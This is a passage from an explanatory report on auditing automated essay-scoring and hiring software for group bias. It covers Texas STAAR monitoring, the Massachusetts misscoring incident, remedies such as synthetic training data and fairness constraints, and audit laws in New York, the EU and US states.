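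The study could not test demographic groups, because neither collection of essays records who wrote them, but its figures allow an estimate of how many essays a group-level monitor would need. The shift between versions varied from essay to essay, with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points depending on the models. An auditor might want to detect whether an update moves one group's scores by 18 points more than another's, which is about a tenth of a standard deviation on this scale. By the sample-size formula used earlier, this would take between about 110 and 520 essays per group for 80% power, if the shift varies as much within each group as it does overall. For five such comparisons with a stricter 1% threshold for each, the range is about 160 to 780. Twenty essays are therefore enough to show that a new version is much harsher overall, but far too few to detect an 18-point difference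 between English learners and other students.

Such a monitor need not cost much. Comparing two versions requires group labels and machine scores but no new human ratings, and the whole study's 110,571 calls cost about $460. A programme could use thousands of old essays, provided it stores the old version's scores before the provider withdraws that version. If scores shift differently across groups, the programme needs human ratings, because the new version might be correcting a bias in the old one.

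### How Texas monitors its engine

STAAR is a much larger case, and the state has published results by group. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that a 2023 redesign gave the exam six to seven times as many written questions. The agency told Menchaca that using only human scorers would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year.

Each essay receives up to 6 points for ideas and 4 for conventions. In spring 2024, according to the Texas Education Agency, people rated a random sample of 9.0% of essays. The software sent people another 16.5% because it had low confidence in its score, and 3.7% because something about the essay or its score was unusual. A separate statistical model measures confidence by predicting whether the machine score will match the human one, and the least certain tenth of essays go to people. The 16.5% is more than a tenth because the original engine and the refitted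 one each flagged essays.

This routing seems to work. On the randomly chosen essays, QWK between the engine and human raters was 0.81 to 0.92, depending on the grade and the quality scored. On the low-confidence essays it was 0.38 to 0.76, and human raters also agreed less with each other. Staff reviewed four monitoring reports every day during testing, including one on the random sample and one on the low-confidence answers.

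The group results come from the random sample. The table shows how far the engine's average essay score was above or below the human average, in standard deviations.

| Group | Ideas | Conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Girls | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Boys | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| Black pupils | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| Latino pupils | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| White pupils | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Pupils from low-income families | +0.03 | 0.00 |
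| English learners | +0.04 | +0.01 |

These differences are tiny. Every essay question also met the state's thresholds in every group. Among the eight two-point reading questions, one missed the threshold for exact agreement among boys and one missed it among English learners.

This is good evidence that the engine kept these groups' average scores close to those human raters gave. It is weaker evidence that equally good essays got equal scores, because a bias may not show up in group averages when an engine pulls scores towards the middle. Texas could test this directly with errors-in-variables regression, because two people independently rate every essay in the random sample, as that method requires.

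The evaluation sample also included essays that Cambium had used to refit the engine. About 17% of the random essays and 29% of the shorter answers went into refitting and validation, so the agreement figures are probably a little too high. Cambium reported similar results for answers it had held back, but the human raters had agreed on most of those, which makes them easier to score.

The range of groups checked has widened but is still narrow. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* explains that a pilot study of spring 2023 answers covered only boys, girls, and Black, Hispanic and White pupils. The 2024 table adds low-income pupils and English learners, but not Asian or American Indian pupils or pupils with disabilities. A bill in the Texas Legislature (2025) proposed that an independent body certify the absence of "any measurable bias" against listed groups, including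 pupils eligible for special education. That is a poor standard, because whether a bias is measurable depends on the sample size.

Refitting the engine each season helps it keep up with changes in how pupils write, but it also makes the engine follow any drift in the raters' scoring. Daily comparisons with those same raters would not reveal that drift. Texas can't simply run last year's essays through this year's engine, because it usually publishes questions after using them and fits new models to each question. It could still mix old essays into the raters' work and check whether the raters now score them differently.

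### What the Texas rescores show

Rescoring requests are another way to monitor scores, but a biased one. In 2025, Dallas submitted 5,420 tests for rescoring and 35% gained points, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Districts choose tests that seem likely to gain, and the agency never lowers a score on review, so some increases are inevitable. In the 2024 random sample, the engine and people gave third-grade essays different scores for ideas about 41% of the time. If the human score were higher in half of those cases, about a fifth of randomly chosen essays would gain points for ideas alone.

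The third-grade results are harder to dismiss. About 85% of the roughly 450 third-grade tests from Dallas gained points, and nearly 40% of the cases gained at least 4 points out of 10. Statewide, about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted gained points. Dallas may have been good at finding the worst errors, or the automatic rules may have given zeros to essays that deserved points. In 2024 those rules gave zeros to about 15% of third-grade essays for being too short or copied, a higher share than in any other grade. The daily monitoring could not have detected this mistake, because those essays never enter the random sample. An easy remedy would be to have people rate a random share of these essays too.

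The agency attributes such changes to the variability of judging writing. In July 2025, a Texas court ruling against districts that had sued over STAAR similarly held that a rescore can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right. That is true of any single essay, but if human rescores of a random sample were consistently higher than the engine's scores for one group, the pattern would still need an explanation. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that changes affected less than 0.5% of all written answers on the 2026 reading exams. This is not an error rate either, since most answers were never rescored.

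Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency has automatically rescored essays by pupils who are within one point of the next performance level. These pupils no longer depend on their district's willingness to pay $50 for an unsuccessful appeal, and human effort goes to the essays where a small error matters most. The policy does not help a pupil whom a three-point scoring error leaves further below the next level. If these rescores, like requested ones, can only raise scores, they will lift pass rates, and an auditor comparing 2025 with 2026 could mistake the increase for progress.

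A new exam will replace STAAR in the 2027–28 school year, and its end-of-year reading tests will have a single essay question, according to the Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The 2024 group results apply only to STAAR, so the state will need to audit scoring on the new exam.

### Two scoring failures

In summer 2025, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some pupils' scores on the state exam did not match their essays. An administrator reread three of them. Two were off by one or two points, and the third had received 0 out of 7 when it deserved a 6. The state's contractor, Cognia, investigated and found about 1,400 misscored essays out of 750,000, across 145 districts, as *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports. The state blamed a temporary technical issue, which it resolved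 in early August, before families received their full reports.

People had also been scoring 10% of the essays as a check. If that sample was random, it contained about 140 of the 1,400 misscored essays. But even if each of the 1,400 had lost three points, the average across all essays would have fallen by less than 0.006 points, which is too little to notice on a chart of averages. A daily list of essays on which the machine and human scores differed by several points might have revealed the problem, because a fault like this produces a few large errors instead of many small ones.

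The second case shows that simpler software needs monitoring too. In September 2026, Texas gave extra credit to about 27,200 pupils for short typed answers on the reading exam, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). The essay engine had not scored these answers. Content experts found them in a yearly review of answers that didn't fit the original scoring rules, such as "ferst" for "first". The change affected some pupils in grades six to eight and some who took the English I exam, and it raised the ratings of nine schools and five districts.

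Neither news report gives the number of affected pupils in each group. Misspelled answers could easily be more common among English learners or pupils with dyslexia, and states have the records needed to check this. If a group writes 10% of all essays and errors are unrelated to group, it should account for about 140 of 1,400 misscored essays. A count above 162 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

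## Acting on a gap and reporting the audit

When an audit or monitoring chart shows a gap, the first step is to find its cause, because a remedy for one cause may be useless for another. For instance, adding English learners' essays to the training data won't help if human raters scored those essays too low.

### Finding the cause

| Possible cause | How to check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
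| Sampling error | Test a fresh sample from the group | The gap shrinks to almost nothing |
| Random rater error | Correct for it using double-rated responses | The gap disappears at the same true score |
| Bias that raters share | Have a second panel, familiar with the group's language, rate the same responses | The panels differ more on this group's responses than on others |
| Too little training data | Train the engine on half of the group's responses, then on all of them | The gap shrinks as the data grow |
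| A feature unrelated to the construct | Compare features among responses with the same true score | A feature with a large weight differs between groups |
| A real difference in skill | Carry out all the checks above | Human ratings show the same gap, and no other check explains it |

A good first step is to draw a fresh sample, because gaps that reach significance in a small sample tend to be exaggerated. Suppose the real gap and the standard error are both 0.05 points. The auditor will flag the gap only if her estimate is above about 0.10, and estimates above that threshold average about 0.125, two and a half times the real gap.

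Hiring tools seldom come with human ratings, but breaking the results down by job can help narrow down the cause of a gap. In the pymetrics data, Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in 8 of 48 computing and mathematical positions but only 2 of 64 sales positions. Most of the games were the same for every position, so the games alone probably don't explain the difference. An auditor would next check which employees each client chose as examples and who applied.

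If a real difference in skill causes the gap, the engine may not need repair. A school may need to teach differently, and an employer still has to show that the skill matters for the job.

### More training data, real or synthetic

If an engine was trained on too few essays by a group, the obvious remedy is to collect more, but the most useful ones can be rare. On the California science test that Wang and colleagues studied, typically under 4% of English learners' answers got the top score. To find 20 more top-scoring answers, a programme would need people to rate over 500 more answers from English learners.

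The researchers' method, BRIDGE, produces artificial answers instead. GPT-4o rewrites the scientific content of another pupil's top-scoring answer in the style of a real English learner's answer. A second model then estimates the probability that a pupil wrote the result, and the researchers keep only answers with a probability above 0.6. They added 20 of these to the training data for each of five questions and compared the effect with three alternatives. The table shows how much wider the gap in top scores between English learners and other pupils was in the engine's scores than in human ratings.

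| Added to the training data | Average widening, in percentage points | Questions where the widening fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.19 | |
| 20 more real top answers | 0.90 | 4 of 5 |
| Copies of the existing top answers | 1.17 | 3 of 5 |
| Paraphrases of the existing top answers | 1.31 | 1 of 5 |
| 20 BRIDGE answers | 0.67 | 4 of 5 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, so BRIDGE's main drawback is the work of generating and checking the answers. Copies and paraphrases probably did little because they repeat what is already in the engine's training data.

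Surprisingly, artificial answers did better than real ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that artificial answers separate content from style more cleanly, but chance is also a plausible explanation. On one of the two questions with the largest improvements, the result varied between training runs by about as much as BRIDGE improved it on average. A programme that uses only one trained engine can't count on getting the average result. The researchers also simulated the scarcity of real answers by setting aside 99% of the training data.

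BRIDGE also assumes that style can change without affecting the score an answer deserves. That is reasonable for a science test, but not for an essay test that marks grammar.

In *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) tried adding synthetic essays to training data at ETS. They showed GPT-4 and GPT-4o five essays by pupils from one racial group and asked each model to infer the group and write new essays in the same style. They added about 1,200 to 3,000 of these, for every group except White pupils, to 10,875 real training essays, then tested a small scoring model on 2,000 other essays.

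| Synthetic essays added | Overall SMD | Lowest and highest group SMD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.15 and 0.18 |
| GPT-4, race guessed correctly | 0.03 | 0.02 and 0.05 |
| GPT-4, race guessed wrongly | −0.01 | −0.02 and 0.02 |
| GPT-4o, race guessed correctly | 0.06 | 0.02 and 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, race guessed wrongly | 0.03 | 0.00 and 0.06 |

Badola and colleagues found that adding synthetic essays to the training data corrected the engine's tendency to score everyone too high. It did not shrink the differences between groups, which were small at the start. Subtracting one constant from every score would have left each group within about 0.04 standard deviations of zero, which only one of the four augmented training sets achieved. They nevertheless conclude that synthetic essays can help to mitigate bias.

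The models predicted the pupils' race correctly for only about a third of the essays, and the essays with wrong predictions helped at least as much as the others, so the benefit probably didn't come from capturing how each group writes. Nobody rated the synthetic essays, and the researchers assumed each one deserved the score they had requested. They also chose the best version of each scoring model using the same 2,000 essays on which they reported its results, so those results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new essays.

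### Changing the engine or its scores

Removing a feature makes sense when its values differ between groups among equally good responses and the scoring guide gives no reason to count it. Removal usually lowers accuracy somewhat, although the loss was small when Loukina and colleagues did this with a speech-scoring engine. Other features may carry the same information, so the auditor has to measure the gap again afterwards.

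With a general language model, a developer can change the prompt instead, but a change that makes scoring less harsh on one test can make it harsher on another. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) compared a short prompt with one containing the full scoring guide. When Llama 3.1 70B gave each essay one overall mark, the full guide reduced its average harshness from 0.39 to 0.05 points on a six-point scale. When it scored English learners' essays on six separate qualities, the full guide increased its harshness from 0.66 to 0.83 points on a five-point scale.

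As an easier correction, Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating the average offset from a small set of human-rated essays and removing it from every score, as Sunkavalli did with the Brazilian essays. They did not test this themselves, but they examined how many essays it takes to detect an offset. With the short prompt, Llama scored English learners' grammar about one point too low, and five essays were enough to detect this. Detecting the 0.05-point offset in overall marks took 515 essays in one part of the data and 1,460 in the other.

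Detecting an offset takes fewer essays than measuring it precisely. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.7, five essays give the average difference only to within about 0.6 points. Measuring it to within 0.1 points takes about 190 essays. The researchers checked after every five essays and stopped as soon as the interval excluded zero, which makes the required sample look smaller than it is.

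Subtracting the same constant from everyone's score leaves the gap between groups unchanged. Subtracting a different constant for each group would close the gap in average errors, but two pupils with equally good essays could then get different scores because of their group.

A *fairness constraint* builds the correction into training. Normally a developer chooses the model that minimises the average squared error. With a constraint, she minimises

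average squared error + *k* × (gap between groups)²,

where *k* sets how much accuracy she is willing to lose for a smaller gap. The software needs group labels during training but not when it scores a new essay. The definition of the gap matters a great deal. If the developer penalises the difference in average scores, the training will also reduce differences that reflect real skill. It is better to penalise the difference in errors at the same true score, but this takes double-rated training essays, and it cannot correct a bias that the raters share.

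### Changing how the score is used

An employer can also keep the scores and lower the cut-off for everyone. In the earlier example of two bell curves half a standard deviation apart, a cut-off at the higher group's average passed 50% of one group and 31% of the other. Lowering the cut-off by one standard deviation passes 84% and 69%, which raises the impact ratio from 0.62 to 0.82. If the groups are the same size, the employer must consider 77% of applicants instead of 40%, and the lower-scoring group still fails about twice as often.

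Sending uncertain cases to human raters works well for occasional large errors and for essays near a pass mark, but it does little about a penalty that affects a whole group. If an engine marks down every English learner's essay by 0.12 points, sending a tenth of them to fair human raters reduces the average penalty only to about 0.11 points.

Withdrawing the tool is the right response when a serious gap remains and the scores affect an important decision, such as who graduates. This can be expensive, as the Texas estimate for scoring STAAR with people alone suggests. The human scores that replace the tool's may also show a larger gap, so an organisation should audit them too.

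### The ban on adjusting scores

US employers cannot legally add points to one racial group's test scores. During the 1980s, many state employment offices reported results on a federal aptitude test as percentiles within an applicant's own racial group, so two people with the same raw score could get different results. Congress ended this practice with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

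The ban rules out some remedies that would work statistically. In the earlier example of two groups with different base rates, every option except selecting all the high scorers would be illegal if the groups were defined by race or sex. Removing a faulty feature or moving the cut-off for everyone does not adjust anyone's score by group.

It is less clear whether fairness constraints are lawful. The finished model applies the same formula to every applicant, so a developer can argue that nobody's result has been altered. A critic can reply that the developer used race to decide what the results would be. An employer considering such constraints needs legal as well as statistical advice.

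### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

US law does encourage employers to look for an equally valid test with a smaller impact, because refusing to adopt one can lose them a disparate-impact case. For software, a search might go as follows:

1. Before seeing any results, decide which measure of job performance to predict and how much predictive accuracy the employer can afford to lose.
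2. Build many versions of the model with different features, training examples and methods.
3. Reject the versions that predict performance clearly worse than the current one.
4. Of the rest, choose the version with the smallest gap in selection rates.
5. Test that version on applicants whose data played no part in the search.

The last step matters because the best result in a large search is partly due to chance. Suppose a developer builds 50 versions, all with a true gap of 5 percentage points, and measures each gap with a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will be only about 0.5 points. In practice, the developer would usually test all the versions on the same applicants, so the errors would be correlated and the smallest measured gap would be closer to the true one, but still too low.

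Showing that two versions are equally valid is often harder than measuring their gaps. With 200 hires, a correlation of 0.30 between scores and job performance has a 95% interval from about 0.17 to 0.42. Comparing both versions on the same hires is more precise, but nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. An employer should therefore keep a record of the versions it tried and why it rejected them. The record would help a court judge whether the search was genuine and help the next auditor avoid repeating it.

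### What a credible report contains

A reader should be able to tell from an audit report exactly what the auditor tested and how far the result extends. The report should include:

- the claim tested and the largest gap the auditor considered acceptable, both fixed in advance
- the version of the system, including the prompt and settings if it uses a language model
- the population, the dates and how the auditor drew the sample
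- the source of the group labels and the share missing
- every group examined, including those with too few people for a conclusion
- an interval as well as an estimate for each gap
- who the human raters were, how they were trained and how closely they agreed
- what the audit could not test
- an expiry date.

Listing every group in the audit report stops a vendor from publishing only the favourable comparisons. The report also needs an expiry date because the people being scored, the raters and the software all change. A year is a sensible maximum for a system in regular use, and any change to the model should end that period early.

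Here is an invented entry:

> The audit tested version 4.2 of the essay engine on the spring 2026 grade 8 writing test. The claim was that equally good essays get the same average score, to within 0.10 points on a four-point scale, whichever group the writer belongs to. Two trained raters independently scored 1,600 essays, 400 of them by English learners, and their scores correlated at 0.70. At the same estimated true score, English learners got 0.18 points less than other pupils (95% interval 0.11 to 0.25), which exceeds the limit. Girls got 0.02 points more than boys (−0.03 to 0.07), which is within it. Pupils with disabilities got 0.06 points less than others (−0.08 to 0.20). The sample included only 50 of these pupils, too few to tell whether the gap is within the limit. School records lacked disability status for 4% of pupils. The audit examined no other groups and did not test whether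 the raters share a bias. These results expire on 30 June 2027, or earlier if the engine, the scoring guide or the test changes.

The vendor could fairly say that the engine met the limit for girls and boys, but not that it is free of gender bias, because the raters might have the same bias. It could not yet claim anything about pupils with disabilities.

### New York's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require published bias audits of commercial hiring software. As DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144* explains, an employer that uses a covered tool for a job in the city must have an independent auditor test the tool every year and publish the results, including impact ratios, on the employer's website. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses such a tool, which characteristics the tool assesses, and how to ask for an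 alternative process or an accommodation.

The audits cover race and sex but not age or disability, and they measure only selection or scoring rates. For this reason, *Null Compliance* (2024) calls them disparate impact audits instead of bias audits. The law does not require an employer to act on a bad result, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although it risks being sued under other laws.

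*Null Compliance* reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because an employer that doesn't use a covered tool has no duty to publish anything. The final version of the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that some employers say theirs do not. An outsider can't tell an employer that has no such tool from one that has wrongly decided it is exempt. Many employers also lack data on applicants' race and sex, so even a willing employer may have little to audit.

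The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, called this enforcement "ineffective" in a review published in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same number and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

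A system based on complaints was likely to struggle. Applicants often do not know that software has screened them, so they have no reason to complain, according to the comptroller's summary (republished by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). The department also had trouble identifying violations by employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has since agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

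Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that the law had led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, even without enforcement. Whether this helped applicants depends on how those employers now choose people, which the law does not require them to measure. None of this evidence shows whether hiring in the city became fairer. The city could make a simple improvement by requiring every large employer to state which hiring software it uses and why it considers each tool covered or exempt. The department could then check the exemptions without waiting for a complaint.

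### Duties in Europe and the American states

The EU AI Act's main duties for AI systems used in hiring and education were due to start in August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that they will now apply from 2 December 2027, and that many of the technical standards companies need are still being developed.

From then on, the EU AI Act's *Article 10* will require developers to examine their training and test data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, take measures to prevent and reduce those biases, and identify gaps in the data. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. Article 10 is broader than New York's law because it covers more than race and sex and requires developers to act on what they find. But it sets no maximum gap between groups and does not require anyone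 to publish each group's results. Developers of hiring and education systems will generally assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor.

Older systems may escape these duties. Under the European Union regulation that changed the dates, a system on the market before December 2027 is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which should include the engines that state exam bodies use, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs have not changed. A private employer could keep using an old, unaudited model indefinitely, so vendors have a reason not to improve their designs.

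Some provisions already apply. Since February 2025 the Act has banned most software that infers people's emotions at work or in education, which affects tools that claim to read enthusiasm or nervousness from a recorded interview. Article 4a, which permits the use of sensitive data to detect bias, is also in force, so developers can begin their checks before the main duties start. National equality bodies, but not the public, can obtain a company's compliance documents through the authority that supervises AI products.

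American states have mostly extended discrimination law to software instead of requiring published audits. California's rules on automated employment decisions, in effect since October 2025, make an employer's testing for bias, or failure to test, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. They also require employers to keep the records for four years. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and requires them to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in employment decisions. Neither covers school exams. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 and then postponed its start from February to June 2026, though that date may have changed since.

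When testing counts as evidence, an employer has a reason to do it well, because a court may examine both whether an audit was done and how good it was. But applicants and the public may see the results only if someone sues.
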